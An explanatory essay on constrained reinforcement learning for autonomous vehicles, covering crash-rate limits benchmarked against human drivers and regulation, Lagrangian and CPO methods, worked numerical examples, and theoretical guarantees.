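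Li and colleagues let the rider choose a risk level, from conservative to aggressive. Hand-written rules combine this level with traffic density to set a cost limit between 0 and 0.1. The limit is small for a conservative rider in heavy traffic and large for an aggressive rider in light traffic. In their worked example, a risk level of 45% and a traffic density of 0.57 give a limit of 0.0595.

It seems reasonable for riders to choose how much time to trade for fuel, since the time and fuel are theirs. Crash risk is different because a rider who accepts more of it to get home sooner also imposes it on everyone nearby, who have not agreed to it.

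### Human crash rates as a yardstick

For a real car, the obvious starting point for setting the limit is how often people crash. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body, compared Waymo's robotaxis with human drivers in the same places from 2021 to 2024. Its *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that the robotaxis had 68% fewer crashes per mile of the kind that people would typically report to the police. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the rates as 4.06 per million miles for people and 1.28 for Waymo.

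The invented trip of 25 km is 15.5 miles, so the human rate becomes

4.06 × 15.5 / 1,000,000 ≈ 0.000063

or 6.3 crashes in 100,000 trips. Over a 5-mile city trip, it would be about 2 in 100,000. The same conversion works for Waymo's own comparisons, which run to June 2026 and separate crashes by severity:

| Kind of crash | Human drivers, per million trips of 25 km | Waymo, per million trips of 25 km |
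|---|---|---|
| Police-reportable (IIHS) | 63 | 20 |
| Any injury (Waymo) | 59 | 10 |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle (Waymo) | 25 | 5 |
| Serious injury or death (Waymo) | 3.3 | 0.2 |

If the crashes in the invented table are police-reportable ones, Fast has 40 per million and is safer than the average human driver. A limit at Waymo's rate would exclude Fast and allow Middle. If the limit is 3.3 serious-injury crashes per million, Fast meets it as long as no more than about 1 in 12 of its crashes seriously injures someone. These conversions are rough, particularly because Waymo's human benchmark leaves out freeways, and a car averaging 75 km/h probably spends most of its trip on fast roads.

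The human crash rate is uncertain because, according to IIHS, around half of all crashes and a third of injury crashes go unreported. If the police hear about only half, the true human rate is nearer 8 per million miles, and the limit for the hypothetical trip doubles to about 13 in 100,000. Driverless car companies have to report far more incidents. Until a rule change in 2025, they had to report even scraping the underside of a car on the way into a car park. After removing duplicates and incidents that were not real crashes, IIHS judged that only 22% of 736 public-road crashes with the automation engaged were serious enough for a person to report.

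A limit based on human drivers also depends heavily on location. Waymo's benchmark for human drivers is 1.95 injury crashes per million miles in Phoenix and 6.71 in San Francisco. Requiring a car to be "as safe as a human driver here" would therefore permit more than three times as many injury crashes per mile in San Francisco as in Phoenix. Waymo's own rates in the two cities are close, at 0.56 and 0.67.

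The two comparisons differ even on which city shows the larger reduction in crashes. IIHS found 35% fewer crashes than human drivers in San Francisco and 71% fewer in Los Angeles. Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes in San Francisco and 65% fewer in Los Angeles. They cover different years and kinds of crash, so both may be right, but a regulator who wanted a single percentage would have to choose between them.

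The benchmark also changes over time. For driving up to March 2026, Waymo put the human rate at 3.91 injury crashes per million miles across all its cities, and three months later the figure was 3.77. Waymo weights the benchmark towards the areas where its cars drive most, so some of that change probably comes from a shift in where the taxis drove. A limit tied to the benchmark would have tightened by 4% in a quarter, even if people drove no better.

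This calculation isn't possible for most other companies because, as IIHS notes, they have to report crashes but not the miles they drive, and only Waymo volunteers its driverless mileage.

### What regulators ask for

Regulators have mostly avoided setting a numerical limit on crash probability. In June 2026 a UN forum adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), the system must match or exceed a competent human driver, and the manufacturer must show that it poses no unreasonable risk. The January draft, quoted in Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* (2026), used the phrase "a competent and careful human driver". Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets much the same standard.

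Neither phrase contains a crash rate. Sidley explains that the draft global technical regulation has no quantitative performance requirements. Manufacturers instead write a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the remaining risk is not unreasonable, and regulators assess it. According to the session report on GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle regulations, Japan's representative similarly said that the drafts rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring on the road than on pass/fail criteria.

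One sentence in the draft does resemble a crash limit, requiring that the system's driving "shall not cause a collision". Written as a constraint, this would be d = 0 for collisions that the car causes, and Parked is the only policy certain to meet it. A manufacturer training an agent would still have to choose a small positive d.

The manufacturer's choice may at least become easier to see. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026) summarises a British proposal of May 2026 that manufacturers should explain how they determine and apply the competent and careful standard. The proposal allows for some manufacturers comparing their system with a model of a reference driver, others starting from how the car should behave, and differences between countries.

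The EU's 2022 regulation on automated driving goes further and suggests 1 death per 10 million hours of operation as an indicative criterion. A trip with Middle takes 24 minutes, so this allows 4 deaths per 100 million trips. Middle has 1,000 crashes in that many trips, so it meets the criterion if no more than 1 crash in 250 kills someone. Slow meets it if no more than 1 crash in 34 does, partly because Slow crashes less and partly because its trips take longer, so an hourly limit allows more deaths per trip.

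There are good reasons to leave the number out of the law. A single figure would suit some roads badly, and manufacturers could meet it by choosing a definition of a crash that favors them. But without a number, the public cannot easily tell how much risk a regulator has accepted. *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), a statement from the FIA, the international motoring federation, calls the rules a beginning and not a definitive validation of the technology.

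### As safe as a human, or much safer?

The case for accepting the average human rate is that people are also injured because of delay. Suppose a robotaxi has just 10% fewer serious-injury crashes than people do. At Waymo's benchmark of 0.21 per million miles, it would prevent about 21 such crashes for every billion miles it took over from human drivers. If it were kept off the road until it was 80% safer, those 21 crashes would still happen in the meantime.

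But the average crash rate for human drivers includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones, so a careful driver who switched to a car of average safety would be less safe. Unlike a fault in one driver, a software fault can also affect every car in the fleet that meets the same situation on the same day.

"Competent and careful" is meant to be a higher standard than the average, but it is hard to turn into a crash rate. Waymo has compared its system's collision avoidance with a model of a driver who is unimpaired and always watching the hazard. For crash rates, it uses all current drivers as the benchmark, both because nobody knows how many miles people drive in that attentive state and because this comparison shows how the robotaxis change safety today.

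In *Waymo Shares Stunning Safety Update* (2026), CleanTechnica welcomes Waymo's results but wants a comparison with cars of the same age that have common driver-assistance features. That comparison would be useful to a city deciding between robotaxis and newer ordinary cars. For someone whose alternative is a fifteen-year-old car, a comparison with the average car is probably more useful.

A much stricter limit can also lead to more crashes if it makes the service so slow or expensive that passengers drive themselves instead. Suppose a regulator lowers the limit on the invented trip from 10 crashes per million to 2, so the car has to use Slow instead of Middle. Each trip then costs 3.10 more in time and fuel. If about 13% of passengers switch to driving themselves, at 63 crashes per million trips, their crashes cancel out the whole improvement. The stricter limit looks much better if those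 passengers take the train.

I don't expect one multiple of human safety to be right in every case. The right multiple depends on what people would otherwise do and on how much must be given up to reduce risk further.

### Who bears the remaining risk?

A limit on total crashes does not determine who gets hurt in them. Waymo had 7 injury crashes involving pedestrians, 93% fewer than the 93 expected from its human benchmark. It had 88 rear-end injury crashes, only 48% fewer than the expected 169, and these made up almost half of all its injury crashes. The counts include crashes regardless of who was at fault.

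People outside the robotaxi also seem to bear more of the remaining crash risk. An airbag deployed in at least one vehicle 0.29 times per million miles, but in the Waymo itself only 0.05 times. So in roughly five out of six of these crashes, only other vehicles' airbags deployed, compared with about one in three for human drivers. One likely reason is that other cars often hit robotaxis from behind, and a frontal impact is more likely to set off an airbag than a rear impact.

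A designer can set a separate limit on injuries to people outside the car. These people don't benefit from a faster trip, so their limit should arguably be stricter than the one for passengers. It should also cover the kilometres a robotaxi drives empty on the way to its next passenger, which a per-trip limit that starts when the passenger gets in would miss.

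## How does a learning algorithm find the cheapest policy within the limit?

The usual method is to adjust the crash price during training, like the collision fine described earlier. It uses a formula known as the Lagrangian, after the mathematician Joseph-Louis Lagrange:

L(π, λ) = E[travel cost] + λ × (P(crash) − d)

The number λ is the multiplier. The bracket is the policy's excess crash probability, which is positive when the policy exceeds the limit and negative when it is below it. When λ is fixed, λ × d is the same for every policy, so finding the policy with the lowest L is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem with a fixed penalty for each crash.

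The algorithm alternates between two steps. It finds the policy with the lowest L at the current multiplier, and then it updates the multiplier:

new λ = max(0, λ + η × (P(crash) − d))

The designer chooses the step size η. The penalty for a crash rises when the policy crashes more often than the limit allows and falls when it crashes less often, but never below zero.

### Running the method on the invented trip

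Let d be 2 in 100,000, so that Fast breaks the limit and Middle keeps it. The multiplier starts at 0, and the step size is 2 × 10⁸, which has to be large because crash probabilities are so small. A round with Fast raises the multiplier by 2 × 10⁸ × 0.00002 = 4,000, and a round with Middle lowers it by 2,000.

| Round | Multiplier | L for Fast | L for Middle | Policy chosen | Change in multiplier |
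|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 10.00 | 10.40 | Fast | +4,000 |
| 2 | 4,000 | 10.08 | 10.36 | Fast | +4,000 |
| 3 | 8,000 | 10.16 | 10.32 | Fast | +4,000 |
| 4 | 12,000 | 10.24 | 10.28 | Fast | +4,000 |
| 5 | 16,000 | 10.32 | 10.24 | Middle | −2,000 |
| 6 | 14,000 | 10.28 | 10.26 | Middle | −2,000 |
| 7 | 12,000 | 10.24 | 10.28 | Fast | +4,000 |

Round 8 is the same as round 5, so the multiplier keeps cycling through 16,000, 14,000 and 12,000. The agent uses Middle in two of every three rounds and Fast in the other. Over a cycle, this gives the same mixture as before, which meets the limit exactly and costs 10.27 per trip, compared with 10.40 for Middle alone.

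The agent doesn't need to know any crash probabilities in advance, but it has to estimate the crash probability of its current policy. If a round lasts 100,000 trips, each crash adds 2,000 to the multiplier and the limit subtracts 4,000 per round. The Fast policy has four crashes in an average round, but in about 24% of rounds it would have two or fewer, and the multiplier would not rise. In real runs, the multiplier therefore changes much less regularly than in the table.

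The first four rounds all use Fast, so the average crash probability starts above the limit. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) points out that the multiplier is proportional to the total excess so far, as long as it never hits zero. Since the multiplier never passes 16,000 here, the average crash probability after 100 rounds is at most 2.08 in 100,000.

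With a step size ten times smaller, the multiplier swings less. It takes 34 rounds to pass the point where the agent switches to Middle, then cycles through 13,600, 13,400 and 13,200. The mixture of policies stays the same.

### When the price follows

If the passenger's value of time doubles to 0.60 a minute, Fast costs 16.00 and Middle 17.60. With a fixed crash price of 14,000, the agent would switch from Middle to Fast, and its crash probability would rise from 1 to 4 in 100,000. With a crash limit, the multiplier instead rises until it cycles through 56,000, 54,000 and 52,000. The agent's mix is again one third Fast and two thirds Middle, so its crash probability is the same as before the value of time doubled.

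The multiplier also measures the cost of the limit. Fast and Middle tie at a multiplier of about 13,333 with the old value of time and 53,333 with the new one, which is what passengers give up for each additional crash prevented. At American prices for time and petrol, they tie at about $33,000. If one crash in 100 killed someone, deaths alone would cost $142,000 per crash at the official value of a statistical life. A designer who accepted that value would then have to conclude that a limit of 2 in 100,000 is too loose.

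### Why the right price is not enough

At a crash price of 13,333, the right mixture scores the same as Fast or Middle alone. Giving the agent the right multiplier in advance would therefore not be enough for it to find the right mixture.

Szepesvári's blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* calls the opposite belief the scalarization fallacy and compares the situation to rock-paper-scissors. If Bob picks each option a third of the time, Alice wins equally often whatever she does. But if she always plays rock, Bob can switch to paper and beat her. Similarly, Fast alone is optimal while the multiplier is 13,333, but stops being optimal once the multiplier is adjusted in response.

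Calvo-Fullana and colleagues give an example that doesn't involve safety. A robot moves between a central area and two areas it has to monitor. From the centre it must go to one of the monitored areas, where it can either stay or return. It should spend at least a third of its time in each monitored area and as much as possible in the centre. Choosing at random between the two available actions achieves this exactly.

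No fixed set of weights leads an algorithm to that policy. Suppose each step in the centre earns 1 point. If steps in the monitored areas earn less than 1, the robot returns to the centre whenever it can, and the points give it no reason to split its visits properly. If one area earns more than 1 and more than the other area, the robot goes there and stays. If all three earn 1 point, every policy has the same score.

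### What to do with a cycle

If training on the invented trip stops at a random point in the cycle and the car uses the latest policy, there is a one in three chance that this policy is Fast, which crashes twice as often as the limit allows.

One remedy is to save the policies from the whole cycle and pick one at random for each trip. This is easy with two policies, but Calvo-Fullana and colleagues note that a neural network that changes a little in every round would require storing an impractically long sequence of networks. Averaging the networks' internal numbers doesn't help, because the average of two networks may behave nothing like a mixture of them.

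One proposed method keeps updating the multiplier after training. During training, the network receives many different multipliers as part of its state and learns a good policy for each. During use, the multiplier rises and falls with the measured excess, and the network switches policies to match. In a simulation, a robot had to spend at least 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of its time in four areas, and it did so in all 100 runs of 200,000 steps.

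That is a reasonable way to patrol four areas, but it would be strange in a fleet of cars. The cars would drive more carefully after a crash, and 100,000 trips without one would lower the multiplier by 4,000, which could make them use Fast again. The average crash rate would meet the limit, but I think the system would be hard to justify to someone hit by a car using Fast.

The designer could also use Middle, which would add 0.13 per trip. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* acknowledges that random choices are hard to justify in applications such as autonomous driving, because they make it harder to explain decisions and hold anyone accountable. But the best policy without randomness is harder to find in general. Even checking whether any such policy meets the constraints is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case.

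The post also suggests stopping the cycle by making the multiplier change faster than the policy. In the table above, the agent finds the best policy for each value of the multiplier before the multiplier changes, so it jumps between extremes. If it changed its policy only slightly in each round while the multiplier reacted quickly, it could settle on using Fast a third of the time. This worked, although slowly, in a simulation with two actions where the agent had to choose one particular action at least half the time. With the speeds reversed, the agent kept switching between the two actions.

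According to the post, most papers on constrained reinforcement learning use the reversed speeds, with the policy changing faster than the multiplier. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019), for example, describes algorithms of this kind. They can find the right multiplier and the right average cost without settling on the right policy. By the post's own account, though, its proposal lacked a complete proof.

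### An exact solution for small problems

If a problem is small and all its probabilities are known, there is no need for rounds. Altman's 1999 book, which the blog post follows here, uses visit frequencies as the unknowns. Let x(s, a) be the average number of times per trip that the agent is in state s and takes action a. The problem is then:

minimise Σ x(s, a) × (travel cost of a in s)

subject to Σ x(s, a) × (crash cost of a in s) ≤ d

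The frequencies also have to be consistent, since the agent cannot leave a state more often than it gets there. For every state s′ on the way:

Σ x(s′, a) = P(the trip starts in s′) + Σ x(s, a) × T(s, a, s′)

The sum on the left is over actions, and the sum on the right is over states and actions. No x can be negative. All of these expressions are weighted sums of the unknowns, so this is a linear programme, which standard software solves efficiently. To recover the policy, we divide x(s, a) by the total of x over all actions in state s, which gives the probability of taking action a in that state.

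On the invented trip, we can treat the choice of driving style as a single decision at the start. The unknowns are the shares of trips that use Fast, Middle and Slow:

minimise 10.00 x_F + 10.40 x_M + 13.50 x_S

subject to 4 x_F + 1 x_M + 0.2 x_S ≤ 2 and x_F + x_M + x_S = 1

The second line counts crashes per 100,000 trips. The solution is one third Fast, two thirds Middle and no Slow.

With n constraints, there is always an optimal policy that makes random choices in at most n states. With one crash limit, an agent could therefore follow fixed rules in every state except one. Such a policy might be easier to explain than one that chooses randomly in many states.

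The optimal policy can also depend on where trips start, which does not happen in an ordinary MDP. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* gives an example that translates roughly to driving. Suppose some trips begin at a junction, where pulling out at once is risky and waiting is safe. All other trips are safe, and each of them makes up for one risky start. If 60% of trips begin at the junction, the agent can pull out at once on two thirds of them. If 80% do, it can pull out at once on only a quarter of them, even though the junction and its traffic are the same.

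Linear programming is impractical for real traffic. If ten nearby vehicles could each have only ten positions and ten speeds, there would be 10²⁰ combinations, each with its own set of variables to solve for. The method also requires the transition probabilities, which nobody knows.

### The duality gap

The values of L in the table help check whether searching for a multiplier can lead to the true optimum, which would be useful for larger problems. A policy within the limit has an excess of zero or less, so its L is never higher than its travel cost. For any multiplier, the lowest L is therefore a lower bound on the travel cost of every policy within the limit.

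This bound is 10.24 at a multiplier of 12,000 and 10.26 at 14,000, and it peaks at 10.27 when the multiplier is 13,333. Finding the multiplier that gives the highest bound is called the dual problem. The duality gap is the difference between that highest bound and the lowest travel cost within the limit. If the agent can mix policies, the lowest travel cost is also 10.27, so the gap is zero. If it had to use the same policy on every trip, the lowest travel cost would be 10.40 and the gap would be 0.13.

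Paternain and colleagues proved that the gap is zero for constrained MDPs under two conditions. Rewards and costs must be bounded, so the theorem doesn't cover the infinite-value fallback. At least one policy must also meet every constraint with some margin (Slater's condition). Middle does so when d is 2 in 100,000, but no policy can when d = 0, because crash risk can't be negative.

The proof relies on the visit frequencies. For any two policies, there is a third whose visit frequencies are the average of theirs, so its travel cost and crash probability are also the averages of theirs. The curve of lowest achievable travel cost against the crash limit is therefore convex, which means that each policy on it is optimal for some multiplier. On the invented trip, the curve is a straight line from 10.40 at a limit of 1 in 100,000 to 10.00 at a limit of 4 in 100,000.

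Neural networks cannot represent every policy, but Paternain and colleagues show that the resulting error can be small. If a network can match any policy to within ε in every state, the visit frequencies are off by at most ε/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99, that is 100 times ε, so the network has to be very accurate for long trips. The bound applies to a policy the network could represent, which training may not find.

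The gap can reappear when the designer is unsure how the environment works. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives a small example in which the transition probabilities can fall anywhere in a range and the policy has to do well under the worst of them. The gap is positive in this example but disappears when the range shrinks to a single value. This matters for driving because designers would like a car to stay within its crash limit under every plausible model of how other people drive.

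### Can one reward express every goal?

The computer scientist Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis is that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximising the expected total of a single reward. Constrained problems look like counterexamples, and *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* concludes that the hypothesis is too limiting for them.

*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) proves that a single reward can express a set of preferences if and only if those preferences satisfy five axioms. Four come from the standard theory of rational choice under uncertainty, and the fifth concerns how preferences carry over from one step to the next. One of the paper's examples is a self-driving taxi between an airport and a university, which has to balance safety, punctuality and energy use.

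Constrained problems can violate two of the standard axioms, independence and continuity. Bowling and colleagues show this in an environment with four possible histories, and the invented trip is another example.

Independence means that someone who prefers one option to another should still prefer it when there is only some chance that the choice will matter. With a limit of 2 in 100,000, Middle ranks above Fast because Fast breaks the limit. Now suppose two thirds of trips will use Middle anyway, and the choice is only about the remaining third. Choosing Fast for those trips gives the mixture that costs 10.27 and stays within the limit, so Fast ranks above Middle.

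Continuity means that if one option is better than a second and the second is better than a third, some blend of the first and third is exactly as good as the second. Here the mixture ranks above Middle, which ranks above Fast. The mixture is already at the limit, so replacing even one trip in a billion with Fast would exceed it. Any such blend ranks below Middle, so no blend of the mixture and Fast is exactly as good as Middle.

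I find the violation of independence easy to accept, because if a company has promised a certain crash rate for its whole fleet, the best choice for one trip depends on the other trips. The violation of continuity is harder to defend, because one extra Fast trip in a billion makes no noticeable difference to anyone's safety.

Skalse and Abate (2023), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, ask whether a single reward can rank all policies in the same order as a constrained objective does. They compare the whole ranking, not only the best policy, because training rarely finds the best policy in a complex environment. They prove that the only candidate is a weighted sum of the original rewards, and that even this fails for a constrained objective except in trivial cases, such as when every policy satisfies the constraint.

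Their constrained objective ranks every policy that stays within the limit above every policy that breaks it. On the invented trip, with a charge of 30 for cancelling, the order from best to worst would be Middle, Slow, Parked, Fast. The crash price would have to be below 387,500 to rank Middle above Slow, but above 500,000 to rank Parked above Fast, so no single price can produce this order.

However, perhaps no one wants a ranking that puts Parked above Fast. A designer may only need a reward that makes a given policy optimal. Skalse and Abate note that such a reward always exists if the policy makes no random choices and depends only on the current state.

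### The method with neural networks

In the worked example, the agent finds the best policy for each new value of the multiplier. With a neural network, that could take a complete training run each time. In practice, the algorithm instead adjusts both the network and the multiplier slightly after each batch of driving.

Lagrangian PPO is a common version. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) is a standard algorithm that keeps each change to the policy small. The Lagrangian version subtracts λ times the crash cost from the reward and adjusts λ during training. In their tests, Ray and colleagues trained the simpler robots for 10 million steps in batches of 30,000, or about 330 batches.

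However, the network responds to a change in the multiplier with a delay. In one experiment by Calvo-Fullana and colleagues, the policy switched about 8,000 training runs after the multiplier passed the value at which it should have, and the multiplier kept rising in the meantime.

If the agent in the invented trip always responds to the multiplier from two rounds earlier, the multiplier swings between 8,000 and 24,000 instead of between 12,000 and 16,000. The agent uses Fast for four rounds in a row and then Middle for eight. The long-run average still meets the limit exactly, but the stretches above the limit last four times as long.

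Damped multiplier updates use a PID controller, which engineers use to solve the same problem in thermostats and cruise control. The ordinary update sets the multiplier by adding up all past excesses. A PID controller also responds to the latest excess and to whether it is growing or shrinking. The multiplier can then start to fall as soon as the crash rate does, before the accumulated total comes down.

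In the delayed example, setting the agent's crash penalty to the multiplier plus 2 × 10⁸ times the latest excess shortens the longest run of Fast from four rounds to three. The gain is modest, partly because the example has no policies between Fast and Middle for the agent to settle on. Damping should help more when the agent can adjust speed and following distance gradually.

### Constrained policy optimisation

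Constrained policy optimisation (CPO), which Achiam and colleagues introduced in 2017, calculates a new multiplier at each update instead of carrying one over from the last. It uses the latest batch of data to estimate how small changes to the network would affect the reward and the quantity limited by the constraint. It then looks for the change that gives the highest estimated reward while keeping the estimate of that quantity within the limit. It considers only policies close to the current one because the estimates are unreliable further away.

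Suppose an update can change only the car's cruising speed, by at most 3 km/h. The current policy crashes on 1.8 trips in 100,000, and the limit is 2. The algorithm estimates that each extra km/h lowers the travel cost by 0.05 and adds 0.1 crashes per 100,000 trips. It raises the speed by 2 km/h, which brings the estimated crash rate to the limit.

If the current policy crashed on 2.5 trips in 100,000, slowing down by 3 km/h would still leave it at 2.2. No permitted change would meet the limit, so the algorithm would reduce the car's speed as much as it could, regardless of travel time and fuel.

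CPO thus tries to stay within the limit throughout training, not only at the end, and "Constrained Policy Optimization" proves a bound on how far one update can exceed it. But CPO needs good estimates to stay within the limit. If each extra km/h actually adds 0.15 crashes per 100,000 trips, the faster policy in the example ends up at 2.1.

### The Safety Gym results

In 2019, Ray and colleagues compared these methods in Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks. A robot had to reach a goal, press buttons or push a box while avoiding obstacles and dangerous areas. The limit was an average of 25 unsafe steps in an episode of 1,000. These are the averages over 18 environments, with three training runs in each:

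| Algorithm | Return | Violation |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, no constraint | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Lagrangian PPO | 0.24 | 0.026 |
| Lagrangian TRPO | 0.331 | 0.018 |
| CPO | 0.784 | 0.593 |

TRPO is an older algorithm related to PPO, and CPO is a constrained form of TRPO. Both columns are relative to unconstrained PPO. A violation of 0 means that the robot stayed within the limit, and 1 means that it exceeded the limit by as much as PPO did. If the limit were 25 unsafe steps per episode and PPO had 125, a violation of 0.593 would be about 84 steps and 0.026 would be about 28.

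CPO therefore missed the limit by a wide margin, which Ray and colleagues attribute to errors in its estimates. OpenAI was surprised that the Lagrangian methods did better, because this contradicted an earlier result. The comparison was not entirely fair to CPO, since it left out a learned failure predictor that the original CPO paper had used. Ray and colleagues also tuned the algorithms by hand and warn that none of the scores shows a method's best possible performance.

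The Lagrangian methods came close to the limit but lost most of the reward. Unconstrained PPO learned to make a four-legged robot walk, but Lagrangian PPO had an average return of 0.0 with the same robot and hardly moved it, which is similar to Parked.

### Ruling out actions instead

In *Deep Constrained Q-learning* (2020), Kalweit, Huegle and colleagues argue that Lagrangian methods only approximately satisfy the constraints during training, and that adding reward and penalties together makes the result hard to interpret. Their agent estimates a value for each action in each state, excludes the unsafe actions, and picks the remaining action with the highest value.

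Blocking unsafe actions only after learning can leave the agent with a worse route. Suppose it can turn onto a safe route worth 2 points or continue towards a partly unsafe route worth 3. An agent that learned without constraints may pass the turning, find the unsafe part blocked and have to take a side road worth 1. Kalweit and colleagues block unsafe actions during learning as well, so the agent learns that continuing is worth only 1 and takes the safe route.

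The method's constraints can also cover a fixed number of future steps without discounting, which allows rules such as fewer than two lane changes in 10 seconds. Such a rule is much easier to understand than a limit on a discounted total. But the method searches only for policies without random choices, so the best it could find on the invented trip is Middle, at 10.40. A short horizon also suits a limit on lane changes better than a limit on the crash probability for a whole trip.

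### Learned multipliers in 2025

Gao, Singh and colleagues (2025) used the Lagrangian method with PPO in *CRLLK* to keep small robot cars in their lane. The agent maximised distance travelled, subject to limits of 0.02 collisions per episode and an average distance of 0.5 decimetres from the lane centre. They updated the policy and both multipliers at the same speed, because waiting for one to settle before changing the other takes too long in a detailed simulator.

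They compared this with PPO using fixed weights, over 100 test episodes in simulation and two training runs:

| | Distance | Lane deviation (limit 0.5) | Collisions (limit 0.02) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned multipliers, discrete actions | 69.0 | 0.66 | 0.17 |
| Fixed weights, discrete actions | 46.6 | 0.99 | 0.38 |
| Learned multipliers, continuous actions | 62.4 | 0.31 | 0.05 |
| Fixed weights, continuous actions | 51.3 | 1.04 | 0.34 |

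The learned multipliers gave better averages on all three measures, although with continuous actions the distances varied so much between runs that the difference may be due to chance. But both versions exceeded the collision limit, one by a factor of 8.5 and the other by 2.5, possibly because the policy learned from discounted collision costs while the limit applied to the undiscounted total.

The update formula that Gao and colleagues print also contains an error. It lowers a multiplier when the cost is above the limit and raises it when the cost is below. This is probably a misprint, but anyone who copied it into a program would penalize the car less for each crash the more often it crashed.

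## What does the constrained formulation guarantee?

Gao and colleagues made the collision limit part of the problem, and their robot cars still exceeded it. This doesn't contradict the theory, because the theory's guarantee covers only a policy that solves the constrained problem. If π* is such a policy, then:

E[C] under π* ≤ d

E[travel cost] under π* ≤ E[travel cost] under π, for every policy π that also keeps E[C] ≤ d

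The crash probability of π* is at most the limit (first line), and no other policy within the limit has a lower travel cost (second line). Both quantities are averages over trips in the designer's model, with its mix of roads, weather and other drivers. The formulation doesn't guarantee that an algorithm will find π* or that the model resembles real driving conditions.

### An average over trips

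When d is 2 in 100,000, a fleet exactly at the limit averages two crashes per 100,000 trips. By chance, it will have three or more crashes in about a third of 100,000-trip batches, so three crashes in one batch is weak evidence that the fleet has exceeded the limit.

The risk can also differ a lot between trips. In the mixture of Fast and Middle, a third of trips have a crash risk of twice the limit, and a policy that makes no random choices can have the same problem. Suppose a car crashes on 1 in 100,000 trips by day and 11 in 100,000 at night, and a tenth of all trips are at night. The average is 2 in 100,000, so the car meets the limit, but someone who works night shifts and travels at night faces five and a half times the permitted risk. Separate limits for day and night would prevent this.

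### How far one update can overshoot

With a neural network, the solution is only approximate, so it matters how far the result can exceed the limit. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, prove that after one CPO update:

expected discounted cost ≤ d + √(2δ) × γ × ε / (1 − γ)²

Here δ limits how much one update may change the policy. ε measures how much the expected future cost changes, compared with following the old policy throughout, if the new policy chooses one action and the old policy chooses the rest. It is the largest such change, up or down, in any state.

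In the paper's experiments, γ is 0.995 and δ is 0.01, so the last term is about 5,600 × ε. In one task, a four-legged robot runs in a circle, each unsafe step counts as 1, and the limit on the discounted total is 10. That total cannot exceed 200, so the bound is informative only if 10 + 5,600 × ε is below 200, which requires ε to be below about 0.034.

The bound is even less useful for crash probability. It limits the possible excess to 1 in 100,000 only if no single action changes the future crash probability by more than about 1.8 in a billion. A new policy that brakes slightly later in an emergency would change it by far more.

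The bound is so loose because it allows for the worst state at every step and for each change's effects to build up over the whole horizon. At γ = 0.999, the last term is about 141,000 × ε. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) extends the analysis to a constraint that also accounts for how much the cost varies, and its bound loosens in the same way. Smaller updates would compensate, but raising γ from 0.995 to 0.999 would require a δ about 630 times smaller.

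Both bounds also leave out errors in estimating costs from a limited number of trips. Ray and colleagues blamed this kind of error for CPO's poor results in Safety Gym.

Achiam and colleagues derive a stricter update that would keep every policy within the limit, provided the first policy is. It penalises each change to the policy, and when γ is close to 1 the penalty is so steep that learning would be very slow. CPO drops that guarantee so that it can take larger steps.

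To compensate for approximation errors, the algorithm adds a safety margin to the cost. This margin is a second network's estimate of the probability of entering an unsafe state within the next 5 or 20 steps. The constraint then starts to bind before the robot reaches the unsafe area. In the paper's tests, the margin almost completely offset the errors.

CPO also did much better in those tests than its bound guarantees. In the two simplest tasks, the cost settled almost exactly at the limit.

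### The last policy

For methods that adjust a multiplier, the usual theorem covers only the average of all the policies produced during training. *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* (Lu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) proves a guarantee for the last policy instead.

Their method adds a small bonus for randomness (entropy) to the objective. The agent then shifts gradually from Fast to Middle as the multiplier rises, instead of jumping between them. If the agent is choosing between Fast and Middle and τ is the weight of the bonus, then:

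share of trips with Fast = 1 / (1 + e^((L for Fast − L for Middle)/τ))

With τ at 0.1 and a multiplier of about 15,600, L is 0.069 higher for Fast, and the agent uses Fast on a third of trips. If the multiplier rises further, the share of Fast falls, the crash rate drops below the limit and the multiplier comes back down. With the same step size as in the earlier table, the multiplier now climbs from 0 and settles instead of cycling. After a dozen rounds it is within 100 of its final value, so the designer can stop training and use the latest policy.

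In larger problems, the bonus also pulls the policy away from the true optimum, so greater accuracy requires a smaller bonus and more training. Lu and colleagues' method needs a number of policy updates roughly proportional to 1/ε^3.5 to get both the reward and the constraint within ε of their targets. Halving the error therefore takes about 11 times as many updates, compared with about 1,000 times as many for an earlier method for several constraints, whose rate was 1/ε^10.

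Many earlier proofs also assumed that an episode could start in any state, which for a car would include the middle of a skid. The new proof does not need this assumption. It covers small problems with a separate entry for every state, and larger problems with a simple class of policies, but not deep neural networks.

### How many trips a proof needs

The number of updates matters less on a real road than the number of trips. Liu, Li and Yang (2026), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs*, prove how many are enough when the learner doesn't know how the environment works. Let S be the number of states, A the number of actions and H the number of steps in a trip. Leaving out constants and logarithms:

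| What the returned policy achieves, with high probability | Trips needed |
|---|---|
| Return within ε of the best, cost at most d + ε | S × A × H³ / ε² |
| Return within ε of the best, cost at most d | S × A × H⁵ / (ε² × ζ²) |

The quantity ζ is the largest margin by which any policy stays below the limit d. The Parked policy never crashes, so ζ equals d here. For the second result, the algorithm trains against a limit slightly stricter than d so that its errors don't push the crash risk above d.

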